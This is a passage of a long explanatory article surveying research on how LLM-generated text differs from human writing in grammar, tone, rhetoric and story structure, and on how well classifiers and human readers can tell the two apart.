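|---|---|---|
| Past participle after a noun ("the plan *produced by the council*") | 235% | 75% |
| Adjectives before a noun | 150% | 104% |
| "Though" and "although" | 129% | 28% |
| Downtoners ("barely," "nearly") | 118% | 57% |
| First-person pronouns | 62% | 108% |
| Contractions | 60% | 139% |
| Clauses joined by a conjunction | 59% | 127% |
| Passives that don't name the agent ("the route was closed") | 53% | 89% |

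Llama's prose is dense in some respects, but its contractions and joined clauses are typical of conversation. GPT-4o's style is more consistently formal, though it uses fewer passives than academic prose. Both models used fewer adverbs than people did, and they also used "because" less often, GPT-4o at 20% of the human rate and Llama at 38%.

Studies disagree about whether machine text contains more passives than human text. *“It is important to consult” a linguist*, a study of ChatGPT's medical and financial advice, cites earlier work that found more. The HAP-E results show that this can't be true of chatbots in general, but they average over six kinds of text and don't rule it out for a particular model or kind of text.

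### Base models writing news

*Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2024) used 13,371 New York Times articles published after the release of the models it tested. Six base models received each article's headline and the first three words of its opening paragraph, then continued the text for up to 200 tokens. An automatic parser labeled the results. The percentages below are shares of all words and punctuation marks.

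| Part of speech | Journalists | Six base models |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns (not names) | 19.7% | 17.4–17.9% |
| Names | 9.6% | 8.8–9.5% |
| Adjectives | 7.6% | 6.7–6.9% |
| Pronouns | 5.3% | 6.1–7.3% |
| Auxiliary verbs | 3.8% | 5.4–6.0% |
| Numbers | 1.8% | 2.0–2.1% |

The models that Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues studied used fewer nouns and adjectives than human writers and more pronouns, which is nearly the reverse of GPT-4o's style. They also used more verb phrases and subordinate clauses. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues suggest that the models' extra numbers and auxiliaries create an impression of objectivity, but the models used only two or three more numbers per thousand words, too few to contribute much to that impression.

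The models' sentences were also more uniform in length. About half of the journalists' sentences had 11 to 30 words, compared with 63–65% of the models' sentences. The journalists wrote slightly more sentences of ten words or fewer and far more sentences of over 40 words (12%, compared with 4–5% for the models).

### Parsing the same articles with a formal grammar

Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed these texts in *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*. They used the English Resource Grammar, which distinguishes 298 types of construction and 1,398 grammatical classes of words. Some of the differences they found in samples of 25,000 sentences were:

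| Construction | Example from the study | Journalists | Models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participial clause | "having tried that" | 1,736 | 1,116 |
| Description added after a noun | "his critics, mostly unnamed" | 826 | 434 |
| Coordinated nouns without articles | "author and commentator" | 311 | 117 |
| Coordinated adjectives | "emotional and spiritual" | 390 | 625 |
| Relative clause | "a vote that many in Europe have seen as a bellwether" | 4,929 | 6,721 |
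| Sentence opening with a conjunction | "But the observation suits him" | 939 | 2,076 |

Journalists used more of the rarer constructions that compress information, while the models relied more on basic ones, such as a subject followed by a verb phrase. The journalists used 56% more participial clauses per sentence, but only about 30% more per word, because their sentences were longer. The individual differences are tentative. Zamaraeva and colleagues compared common constructions across nine human and machine datasets, and none of the differences remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

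A detailed grammar can reveal differences that part-of-speech labels miss. For example, "law" is a noun in both "the law changed" and "there is a law that drivers must wear seat belts," but in the second, a clause after the noun states what the law is. Both journalists and models used the word, but only the journalists used it in the second way. The researchers acknowledge that a larger sample of machine text might contain this use, or any other use missing from the current one.

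Zamaraeva and colleagues also compared 12 journalists with one another. Two journalists usually differed more from each other in their overall use of grammar than a journalist differed from a model, so the researchers describe a model as an "average" human author. Some journalists contributed little more than 100 sentences, and small samples exaggerate differences, but the pattern held when the researchers took equally small samples from the models. Subject matter is harder to rule out as an explanation, because a journalist often covers a single area, such as sports or politics, while a random sample of a model's paragraphs mixes them all. A fairer test would compare each journalist with a model writing from that journalist's headlines.

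### A newer generation of models

Gude and colleagues repeated the experiment with New York Times articles from February to May 2025 and six instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and three sizes of Qwen 2.5. Journalists' grammar had hardly changed since 2023, but the models' grammar had:

| | Journalists, 2023 | Base models | Journalists, 2025 | Newer tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
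| Tokens per sentence | 22.3 | 18.2–19.4 | 22.2 | 25.6–29.9 |
| Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer | 33% | 35–39% | 32% | 1–4% |
| Fragments | 13% | 10–13% | 12% | 2% |
| Seconds to parse a sentence of 36–40 tokens | 28 | 24–30 | 30 | 17–25 |

Two of the constructions that most distinguished the newer models from journalists were an adjective before a noun, as in "historical epics," and a participial phrase at the end of a sentence, as in "killing all on board." Journalists used more names, measurements and clauses that report what somebody said, while GPT-4o rarely quoted anyone.

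These results help explain conflicting findings on participial clauses. Zamaraeva and colleagues found fewer in machine text than in human text and noted that this contradicted earlier work on GPT-3.5. But they tested base models, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gude's newer models had all been instruction-tuned. Genre can't explain why the two news studies found opposite results, since both used opening paragraphs from the same newspaper.

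The reason the newer models' text lacks specific detail is less certain. No model had access to the reporters' facts, so each had to invent details or leave them out. The base models often invented them, as in a paragraph where a US senator discusses $650 million in military aid to Egypt. The newer models more often left them out. A model supplied with a reporter's notes might use constructions for names and amounts much more often.

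### Are the sentences longer or shorter?

In Terčon and Dobrovoljc's survey, some papers reported that machine text had longer sentences on average, some reported shorter ones and one reported no significant difference. In the two news studies, which used material from the same newspaper, base models wrote sentences 13–19% shorter than the journalists', while the newer tuned models wrote sentences 15–35% longer.

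The type of model is therefore a better explanation than genre, but the prompts also differed. Gude and colleagues told the tuned models to act as professional journalists and write a paragraph of about two or three sentences, which might lead a model to put more into each sentence. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, though, because the chatbots in The Economist's comparison also wrote longer sentences than people did, according to the excerpts in Gruber (2026).

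Findings on variation in sentence length agree more. Two papers in the survey reported that sentence length varied less in machine text, and Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues found the same for base models. The newer models almost never produce short sentences, which also suggests less variation.

### Is the grammar more complex?

Of the five papers in the survey that found a difference in syntactic complexity, four reported that machine text was more complex. *Human Variability vs. Machine Consistency* (2024), which measured 250 features in four kinds of text, also found that models wrote more cognitively demanding text than people did. But the newer models in Gude's study wrote longer sentences that a grammar program could parse more easily.

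Much of the disagreement comes from researchers measuring complexity differently. Some count the levels of dependency in a sentence or measure the length of its T-units (main clauses with any subordinate clauses attached). Others measure mean dependency distance. All three tend to rise with sentence length, which could account for some of the higher scores. Parsing time at a fixed sentence length more closely reflects how many analyses the parser has to process. By that measure, text from base models was about as complex as journalists' writing, and text from the newer models was simpler.

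How the grammar of machine-generated text compares with that of human writing also depends on who the human writers are. According to *llm style*, Reinhart's annotated reading list, the ChatGPT essays in *Identifying ChatGPT-generated texts in EFL students' writing* were more syntactically complex than those by university students in Japan. A chatbot could easily use more complex grammar than these learners of English but simpler grammar than a New York Times reporter.

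Even dependency distance can give two answers for the same text. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues compared sentences of similar length and found slightly longer distances in human text. In sentences of 21 to 30 words, the mean was 3.64 for journalists, 3.62 for Falcon and 3.51 to 3.53 for the other five models. They then asked how close each sentence came to the shortest distances its structure would allow:

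Ω = (D_random − D) ÷ (D_random − D_min)

D is the sum of the dependency distances in the sentence. D_random is the expected sum for a random word order, and D_min is the smallest sum possible for the same links between words. A random order therefore scores about 0 and the best possible order scores 1.

In "He buys a book," the distances between linked words add up to 4. With four words and three links, a random order would average 5, and the minimum is 3, for "He buys book a." The score is (5 − 4) ÷ (5 − 3) = 0.5. English grammar rules out that order, so writers can't always reach 1.

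Human sentences had higher Ω scores than those of all six models, meaning that their words were ordered more efficiently for their grammatical structure. Journalists also chose structures that required longer links between words, so a human sentence could be both more complex and better arranged.

Readers may still find machine text harder to understand, regardless of the parser's timings. According to Reinhart's list, *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) found longer dependencies and more stacked nouns in the output of most of the LLMs tested.

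### Do models use more adjectives or fewer?

Terčon and Dobrovoljc conclude that models use fewer adjectives than people, but only two papers in their survey directly support this. One, the news study of base models, found that adjectives were 10–12% rarer than in the journalists' text. The other found that ChatGPT used fewer adjectives to modify nouns in medical texts.

Later work on essays found the opposite. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports that essays written by LLMs contained 33% more adjectives than those by people, as well as 14% more nouns and 50% fewer pronouns. Even when asked for minimal edits to human essays, models increased adjective use by 40–87%.

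In HAP-E, base and tuned models can be compared on the same mix of genres. The base Llama models used adjectives before nouns at 79–83% of the human rate, the tuned Llama models at 100–104% and GPT-4o at 150%. The news studies fit this pattern, because the base models used fewer adjectives than journalists and the newer models favored phrases such as "historical epics."

The type of model therefore explains most of the conflict. The tuned models were given an extra instruction to match the original style, but that is no obvious reason to add adjectives. Model type doesn't explain the medical result, since ChatGPT was also a tuned model, but genre may. Human medical writing often needs adjectives such as "acute" and "chronic," so vaguer machine text could contain fewer of them.

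### Which findings recur?

The increase in nominalizations has the broadest support. It appears in HAP-E, Herbold's comparison of essays by students and two GPT models, and the Japanese university study. These studies used different human writers and tasks. The Economist's comparison found the same increase in the chatbots of 2026. The increase is characteristic of tuned models, however, and the base models in HAP-E used slightly fewer nominalizations than people did.

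The next best supported difference is that machine-generated text contains more participial clauses than human writing. HAP-E and Gude's news study both found this, using different programs to identify the clauses, and so did earlier work on GPT-3.5. But HAP-E and the news study both tested GPT-4o and models from the Llama 3 series, so they provide less independent evidence than two studies of unrelated models would.

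The evidence on coordination is less clear. Several papers in the survey found more of it in machine text, and GPT-4o used phrasal coordination at nearly twice the human rate. But GPT-4o also joined whole clauses much less often than people did, so a count of all conjunctions can hide two opposite changes. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* found that conjunctions were more typical of original scientific papers than of LLM paraphrases, which had more adverbial clauses. LLMs may use different grammar when they paraphrase than when they write new text, but no study has compared the two with the same models and the same kinds of coordination.

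Base and tuned models both tend to use fewer names than people do. Three papers in the survey reported this, and the results of both news studies agree. It may be due more to the models' lack of information than to their grammar.

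## How do tone, argument and storytelling differ?

An essay needs what linguists call "stance" and "engagement" as well as information and correct grammar. Stance is the way writers show how certain they are, how they feel about a claim and how visible they want to be. Engagement is the way they bring readers into the text, for example by asking a question. Story writers make other choices, such as whether the narrator explains the theme.

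### Stance and engagement in essays

Jiang and Hyland (2025), in *Does ChatGPT write like a student?*, compared engagement in 145 argumentative essays by British students (78,060 words) and 145 by GPT-4 (72,819 words) on the same topics, such as fox hunting and the lottery. Jiang and Hyland (2026), in *Taking a stance*, counted stance markers in the same essays. In both studies, they searched the essays for expressions on prepared lists and checked each occurrence by hand. The examples below are invented, and the rates are per thousand words.

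| Marker | Example | Students | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stance** | | | |
| Hedge | The new route *may* cut waits. | 21.25 | 7.46 |
| Booster | The new route will *certainly* cut waits. | 9.88 | 3.05 |
| Attitude marker | *Unfortunately*, the buses are late. | 3.22 | 1.68 |
| Self-mention | *I* support the council. | 3.20 | 0.08 |
| **Engagement** | | | |
| Reader mention | *We* all depend on buses. | 6.39 | 2.20 |
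| Directive | *Consider* a passenger at midnight. | 6.12 | 1.84 |
| Appeal to shared knowledge | Buses are, *of course*, cheaper than trams. | 1.59 | 1.28 |
| Question | Who pays for late buses? | 1.72 | 0.08 |
| Personal aside | The route *(which I use daily)* is slow. | 1.17 | 0 |

The students used both stance markers and engagement markers about three times as often as GPT-4. GPT-4's 145 essays contained only six questions and no personal asides, while the students' essays contained 134 questions. This fits the shortage of question marks and parentheses that Terčon and Dobrovoljc reported.

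GPT-4 used fewer hedges and fewer boosters than the students, so it did not simply sound more confident. It used 2.4 hedges for every booster, and the students used 2.2. If sentences averaged 20 words, GPT-4 used about one hedge or booster every five sentences, and the students used about three.

The size of the gap depends partly on the choice of human writers. The student essays contain far more stance markers than published research articles do, and Jiang and Hyland suggest that inexperienced writers may overuse them. GPT-4's essays contain fewer stance markers than research articles but more engagement markers. The student and GPT-4 essays also come from different periods. Some of the students were writing before the Channel Tunnel opened in 1994, because they look forward to its completion.

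The prompt may also have widened the gap. The sample prompt in *Taking a stance* gives GPT-4 the role of an expert in academic writing, and we would expect an expert to write less personally than a student. But the version Hyland gives in *Rethinking AI in Writing Pedagogy* asks for a competent student writer, so it is unclear which role GPT-4 received.

All five of Jiang and Hyland's studies of ChatGPT, including *Rhetorical distinctions* (2025), use these same 290 essays, so they can't confirm one another. Herbold et al. and Mizumoto et al. provide more independent support. Both found that other groups of students used more epistemic markers (expressions of how sure the writer is, such as "I think") than ChatGPT did. But all these studies tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so they don't show how current chatbots argue.

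### Is machine-generated text more positive?

GPT-4's essays contained about half as many attitude markers as the students', which suggests a cooler tone. Other evidence points the other way. Mansfield, Laudenbach and Brown (2026), in *Beyond the “Feeling” of AI*, used an enlarged version of the HAP-E corpus, with 12 models instead of six. They scored each sentence with GoEmotions, a classifier trained on 58,000 Reddit comments that people had labeled. It covers 28 categories, including "neutral," and a sentence can belong to more than one. These are some of the rates for academic writing:

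| Category | Human | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B | Gemma 2 27B | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 88.6% | 65.5% | 73.0% | 71.2% | 84.1% |
| Approval | 8.3% | 31.7% | 20.1% | 21.5% | 16.3% |
| Admiration | 1.0% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 0.8% |
| Optimism | 0.5% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| Disapproval | 1.1% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

In academic writing, GPT-4o expressed approval almost four times as often as human authors did, and admiration more than five times as often. Across all six kinds of text, the gap was about twofold. GPT-5 Mini was much flatter in tone than GPT-4o. It expressed admiration slightly less often than people did, but approval about twice as often. GPT-5 Mini is the smaller version of its generation, so the difference from GPT-4o may reflect its size as well as its newer training.

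The classifier labels a sentence "approval" if it resembles approving Reddit comments, a criterion that only loosely fits academic prose. It gave that label to GPT-4o's claim that combining approaches empowers us to meet the challenges of our time. It also gave it to a human sentence saying that mobility "may, in turn, have a positive impact" on collaboration. The approval rates therefore can't distinguish sweeping praise from a cautious positive finding. Mansfield and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier misses hedges, and they rely on examples to argue that GPT-4o's approval is more emphatic.

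The two sets of results are compatible. A sentence can praise its subject without an attitude marker, as in "This approach empowers communities." The human writers also differ. Students arguing about fox hunting have more reason to show their feelings than scientists reporting results, so GPT-4 could easily sound cooler than the students while GPT-4o sounds warmer than the scientists.

### "Not X but Y"

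People often complain that chatbots write sentences such as "This is not a bus stop. It is a promise to the community." These correct a claim that nobody has made and replace it with a grander one. Rhetoricians call this kind of correction epanorthosis, in which speakers return to a statement to strengthen, soften or withdraw it. Cicero complained that the conspirator Catiline was still alive, then corrected himself: "Lives? Nay, he even comes into the Senate."

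In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) counted three forms of this rhetorical figure: "not X but Y," "not only X but Y" and "Not X. Y." Three sizes of Claude wrote the machine texts from prompts that did not mention rhetoric. The rates are per 10,000 words.

| Genre | Human | Claude | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
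| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Informal answers to questions | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 |
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 |

Claude overused the figure in speeches and underused it in informal answers. These were the only two statistically significant differences, and neither would remain significant after correcting for the seven tests. The samples are also very small. Claude's rate for informal answers comes from 21 passages of a few hundred words each, so it probably reflects a single occurrence, compared with about six expected at the human rate.

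The counting program may also have exaggerated the human rates. Boggia tested an Italian version against text that two people had labeled. In machine text, 82% of the program's hits were real corrections, compared with only 17% in human text, because people often use "not" and "but" for ordinary contrasts. The English program had no such test. If it were equally imprecise, the rates for informal answers would be about 1.4 for people (8.2 × 0.17) and 1.1 for Claude (1.3 × 0.82), and Claude's underuse would almost disappear. The machine-to-human ratio for speeches would rise from 2.2 to about 11.

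Claude's overuse of the figure in speeches is therefore a safer finding than its close match with human writing in argumentative essays. Some of the difference in speeches may still be due to when the speeches were written, since the human speakers include Jefferson and Lincoln. The human essay sample is a single book, John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, and in Italian essays Claude used the figure 57 times per 10,000 words, more than twice its English rate. Graphite also found the habit in GPT-6 Astra, which favored "not simply."

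### What happens in machine-written stories

An editor can remove a "not X but Y" in seconds, but changing a plot takes much more work. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) tested whether human and machine stories differ in their narrative choices, apart from their wording. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write a prompt of up to 120 words for each of 10,272 published short stories. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 then wrote stories from the prompts. Including the originals, the collection contains 61,608 stories averaging about 4,750 words.

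The researchers turned the stories into data in four steps:

1. For 100 of the prompts, GPT-5.1 converted all six stories into outlines of their characters, events, setting, use of time and other elements.
2. GPT-5.1 compared the outlines for each prompt and noted where they diverged.
3. From these notes, GPT-5.1 proposed 408 questions with fixed answers, such as whether the narrator explicitly comments on the theme. The researchers merged near-duplicates, which left 304 questions, or features.
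4. Gemini 3 Flash read every story in full and answered the questions.

They then trained a classifier on the answers, leaving out 47 features that depended on style. On new prompts, it separated human from machine stories with a macro F1 of 0.93. Including the style features raised this to 0.96. The 39 features in the style category scored 0.86 on their own, and a set of 30 narrative features scored 0.85.

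Identifying which of the six sources wrote a story was harder. The narrative features scored 0.68, compared with about 0.17 for guessing. Human stories were the easiest to identify, followed by Claude's and GPT's, while the classifier often confused DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi. Claude's plots escalated less than the others, and GPT's relied more on gossip. Classifiers that used the text itself scored above 0.99 on both tasks, so narrative features are not the best way to identify a source. Their advantage is that they show how the stories differ:

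| Narrative choice | Human stories | Machine stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Characters debate philosophy | 34% | 59% |
| There are no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The protagonist's choice resolves the plot | 46% | 69% |
| The resolution is inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| The protagonist is morally mixed | 59% | 38% |
| Emotion appears mainly through the body | 38% | 81% |
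| The text mainly names emotions | 29% | 8% |
| The story refers to specific works or authors | 47% | 24% |

A typical machine story follows one plot to a resolution that the protagonist chooses, and its narrator explains what the story meant. Human stories jump around in time slightly more, averaging 2.40 on a five-point scale compared with 2.12 for the models. Among the six stories for each prompt, the human story had the most unusual combination of features 58% of the time, compared with 17% expected by chance, so machine stories resemble each other in more than stock names and settings.

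Russell and colleagues also write that 67% of human stories and 39% of machine stories break the fourth wall, meaning that they acknowledge the reader or their own fictionality. Those figures are average scores of 0.67 and 0.39 on a scale of how much a story does this, and they don't show what share of stories do it at all. The same mistake affects the figures for addressing the reader directly (28% and 7%), but human stories still score higher, which agrees with the essays, in which GPT-4 rarely addressed the reader.

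The prompts may account for some of these differences. Gemini had to convey each story's theme, and one prompt asks for events "forever altering" a scientist's "perspective on the living and the dead." A model that follows this prompt will probably write about inner change and may well state the theme. The original authors had no such instructions. A 120-word prompt also has little room for subplots.

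Length could also matter, because DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi averaged about 3,000 words per story and the human authors averaged 6,400. The classifier did just as well on human and machine stories of similar length, so length doesn't explain how it separates them. But that test doesn't show whether the gap in subplots would remain at similar lengths.

### Plot formulas in Chinese web fiction

Researchers can also start from an existing list of plot events. In 1928 the Russian scholar Vladimir Propp reduced about 100 folktales to 31 "functions," such as the hero's departure or a gift of magical help. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adapts these into 34 functions for Chinese web novels, which are often very long serials. Propp's magical helper becomes a "golden finger," any extraordinary power or advantage the hero acquires.

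Three models each continued the same opening text five times. Doubao's five continuations followed only two sequences of narrative functions, which differed in a single step. In both, the hero learns of a misfortune, gains information, meets a helper and acquires a new ability. DeepSeek-R1 varied the order more, but all five of its continuations included a victory or defeat.

Ma and colleagues say that human writers are less rigid, but they did not ask any people to continue the same opening. Human web novels are formulaic too. In the researchers' sample of six common plot types, such as battles and difficult tasks, at least 60% of the examples of each type followed its usual pattern. The experiment therefore shows that some models repeat their plots, but it does not measure how much more they do so than people would.

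The study attributes the repetition to the models' poor understanding of narrative functions. In a test on two short passages, the best models identified only 36% of the functions, and GPT-4o identified 18%. But Doubao tied for the best score and had the most repetitive plots, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts. Recognizing functions from Propp's specialist list is also a different skill from plotting a story, which many novelists do without having heard of Propp.

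### Can a language model measure a story?

The low scores on that test give reason to doubt story labels produced by models. Ma and colleagues used Qwen3, one of the two best scorers, to label their sample of human plots, but people then reviewed and corrected the labels. StoryScope depends on nearly 19 million answers from Gemini, too many for people to check individually.

Russell and colleagues tested Gemini's answers on a small sample. The answers were very consistent over five runs, though a model can repeat the same mistake. Two people also answered 240 questions about 12 stories. Gemini agreed with one of them 92% of the time and with the other 80%, while the two people agreed with each other 77% of the time. Gemini was about as reliable as a human reader on this sample, probably because StoryScope's questions are plainer than Propp's functions. But 240 answers can't cover all 304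 questions even once, so the test provides little evidence about any particular feature.

Random mistakes by Gemini would make human and machine stories look more alike than they are. Mistakes can create a false difference only if they favor different answers for the two groups. If Gemini was wrong 14% of the time, its average rate of disagreement with the two people, mistakes alone could produce a gap of at most 28 percentage points. That would require all the mistakes to raise one group's figure and lower the other's. The gap in bodily emotion is over 40 points, too large for mistakes alone to explain. The 25-point gap in comments on the theme is within the limit, though such one-sided mistakes are unlikely. Differences of a quarter of a point on a five-point scale are much less certain.

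Prose style may be one source of one-sided mistakes. The outlines in the early steps removed most of the wording, but Gemini answered the final questions from the full stories. A solemn closing sentence might lead it to report an explicit theme where a human reader would not. Russell and colleagues tested this by having Gemini rewrite clichés and overwrought passages in 278 of its own stories. The classifier's score fell only from 0.955 to 0.939, so those passages had little effect. But Gemini both rewrote the stories and answered the questions about them, and the new versions may have kept its other habits. A stronger test would have people and a model from another company answer the 30 most important questions about the same stories, without knowing who wrote them.

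## Can style show whether a person or a particular model wrote a text?

Classifiers can often separate human from machine text, and even one model's text from another's, when the texts resemble those they were trained on. They do much worse on text from unfamiliar models and on unfamiliar kinds of writing. Their mistakes matter most when somebody uses a classifier to accuse a particular person.

### Sorting the HAP-E texts

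Reinhart and colleagues trained a random forest on the grammatical features of the HAP-E corpus to identify the source of each text as a person or one of six models. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. Most errors confused two sizes of the same model, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. A classifier that always recognized people and the right pair of models, but guessed at random between the two sizes, would score 57% (4 ÷ 7), so the random forest could tell the sizes apart to some extent.

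The classifier labeled 4.2% of machine texts as human and 9.8% of human texts as machine-made, so it told the two apart correctly about 95% of the time. Six of every seven test texts came from a model, so a program that always answered "machine" would have been right 86% of the time.

The task is easier with only one candidate model. Reinhart and colleagues also trained classifiers to separate human text from the output of a single model, and these were typically right 93–98% of the time. They did as well when trained on HAP-E and tested on a second collection, or the other way around. But the two collections are similar, with continuations by the same six models and shared genres such as news, fiction and academic writing.

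Accuracy fell sharply on scientific abstracts from arXiv and abstracts that GPT-3.5 wrote from the same papers' titles. Classifiers trained on text from instruction-tuned models still did better than chance, but those trained on text from base models were right only 50% of the time. Because this test changed the model, the genre and the prompt together, we can't tell which caused the drop.

### Why a near-perfect score may not carry over

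Colando and colleagues reached 99.46% accuracy with much the same features. Their classifier sorted 1,470 test documents into three classes: student reports from before ChatGPT, articles by statisticians, and machine text. None of its eight mistakes was labeling a student report as machine text. But the test included only about 170 student reports, so the true rate of that error could still be nearly 2%.

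The classifier could also succeed without learning much about who wrote a text. All the student reports came from one assignment, while the machine texts were continuations of journal articles. One of the strongest signs of a student report was a high rate of words such as "I," "my" and "we." We would expect those words in a class project, and a model given the same assignment might use them too.

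Even within the reports, the classifier's success depended on the section. Colando and colleagues divided each report into fifths and estimated the probability that each part belonged with the student reports. For reports from before ChatGPT, the average was 97.2% for the middle fifth but only 32.6% for the first, which is roughly the introduction. The same students wrote both parts, but their introductions were more like the statisticians' articles than their middle sections were. If the classifier can't recognize students' writing across sections of a report, we shouldn't expect it to recognize their writing in a history essay or a blog post.

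*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* gives an extreme example of this problem in Russian. In its corpus of 1,882 documents, the label recording each document's source separated human from machine texts with a median AUC of 1, without any use of the text itself. The study also found that when the same model wrote for the same task from differently worded instructions, the scores from all four detection methods shifted, three in one direction and one in the other.

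A single stylistic difference is unlikely to explain why some detectors work better than others in new conditions. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) compared detectors' success in such conditions with features such as MATTR, a measure of vocabulary variety. The correlation between MATTR and success was about 0.3 for new models, 0.1 for new kinds of text and close to zero for new prompts.

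### Does each model have its own idiolect?

Linguists call one person's distinctive way of using language an idiolect. In Scientific American's *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style*, Karolina Rudnicka argues that chatbots have idiolects too. Rudnicka noticed that ChatGPT prefers "glucose" and Gemini prefers "blood sugar," and compared hundreds of their short texts about diabetes using Burrows's Delta, in which a smaller distance means a more similar style. A random tenth of the ChatGPT texts had a distance of 0.92 from the whole ChatGPT collection and 1.49 from Gemini's. For a tenth of the Gemini texts, the distances were 0.84 from Gemini and 1.45 from ChatGPT.

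These figures make each chatbot look slightly more consistent than it is, because each sample was included in the collection it was compared with. All the texts were about diabetes, so they can't show whether the same habits would identify a chatbot on another subject.

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, tested the idea on a much larger scale. They gave the same varied prompts to 2024 versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek and collected 11,000 responses from each. A neural network trained on 10,000 responses per chatbot identified the source of the rest 97.1% of the time. It relied little on word order, since accuracy was still 88.9% when the researchers removed punctuation and shuffled the words of each response.

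Part of what identifies a chatbot is how it lays out an answer. When the researchers replaced the text with a placeholder and kept only formatting such as headings, bullet points and bold type, a classifier was right 73.1% of the time.

Two studies from late 2026 found that newer models are also distinguishable. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) used classifiers to sort product reviews written by people and six models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. The classifiers recognized over 95% of the human reviews but often confused GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.2 Pro. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) compared models from eight families and pairs of models within families.

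| Study | Candidates | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Five chatbots | 97.1% | 20% |
| Sun and colleagues | Four sizes of Qwen 2.5 | 59.8% | 25% |
| Gupta and Ishihara | Six models and people | 87% | 14% |
| Modarres and colleagues | Eight model families | 81% | 12.5% |
| Modarres and colleagues | Two Llama models (six pairs) | 61–72% | 50% |

The scores in the table don't rank the methods, because the studies used different models, tasks and amounts of training text. But both studies that tested models within a family found them much harder to tell apart than models from different families.

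Gupta and Ishihara's classifier may also have picked up something other than style. One list of its 20 most useful words and phrases includes "I've," "don't," "you're" and three other contractions twice each, most likely because some texts had straight apostrophes and others had curly ones, so the program counted the two forms of each contraction as different words. That difference could come from the software that stored a review as easily as from the review's author.

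Accuracy also depends on how much freedom the task gives the model. In one test by Modarres and colleagues, the classifier identified the right model for 95% of arguments and pieces of advice and 88% of creative texts, but only 36% of texts that rewrote an existing one and 39% of texts that combined material from several sources. In those last two tasks, the prompt supplies much of the content and structure, so less of the text reflects the model's own style. A classifier that works well on stories may therefore work poorly on a student's draft that a chatbot has edited.

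All these classifiers had to choose from a fixed list of candidates, so they would name the wrong source whenever the true one was not on the list. Sun and colleagues tested this case by leaving one model out of the training data, then having the classifier attribute that model's responses to one of the others. It attributed 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT, and often attributed Claude's and Gemini's responses to ChatGPT as well.

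These errors also suggest that the models share some habits. The classifier could not answer "none of these," but if Grok's style were equally far from every other model's, we would expect the classifier's guesses to be more evenly spread. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* cites research finding that models from different companies give very similar answers to open-ended prompts.

Models can share tendencies and still have idiolects because some features separate them from people and others separate them from one another. In HAP-E, for example, frequent nominalizations help to identify tuned models in general, while contractions help to distinguish GPT-4o from the larger tuned Llama, which used more of them. Most of Graphite's markers were unique to one model family, while StoryScope's narrative features separated human from machine stories better than they separated the models from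 one another.

### Can readers recognize machine text?

Some people can recognize machine text very well. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked nine native English speakers to judge 60 nonfiction articles. Half came from American publications, and GPT-4o wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. Five of the readers often used chatbots for writing tasks such as editing and copywriting. The other four used them only for other purposes or not at all.

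| | Four non-users | Five frequent users |
|---|---|---|
| Machine articles identified | 57% | 93% |
| Human articles labeled as machine-made | 52% | 3% |
| Average confidence (out of 5) | 4.0 | 4.4 |

The non-users did little better than chance but were nearly as confident as the frequent users. They tended to treat any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. The frequent users knew which words chatbots overuse and noticed predictable sentence structures and quotations that all sounded alike.

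The five frequent users then judged another 240 articles, including some by Claude and OpenAI's o1-pro. Their majority verdict was wrong on only one of the 300 articles, a machine article that they took for human. Individual readers were less reliable. One mistook 12% of the human articles for machine articles, and another recognized only 5 of 30 ordinary o1-pro articles as machine-generated.

Nine readers are too few to show how well chatbot users in general would do. The researchers also looked for frequent users after one such reader scored almost perfectly on the first 60 articles. The four others they recruited did well on the same articles, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But all five may owe some of their skill to writing and editing experience rather than to using chatbots. The best way to find out would be to test many more people and compare editors who use chatbots with editors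 who don't.

### How often is a flag right?

A false-positive rate is the share of human texts that a detector wrongly flags as machine-made. A teacher usually wants to know instead how likely it is that a flagged text came from a machine. That also depends on what share of all the texts checked are machine-made.

Suppose that a school collects 1,000 texts, of which 100 are machine-made, and that the HAP-E error rates apply. The classifier misses 4.2% of the machine texts and flags 9.8% of the 900 human ones:

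| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine texts | 96 | 4 | 100 |
| Human texts | 88 | 812 | 900 |
| Total | 184 | 816 | 1,000 |

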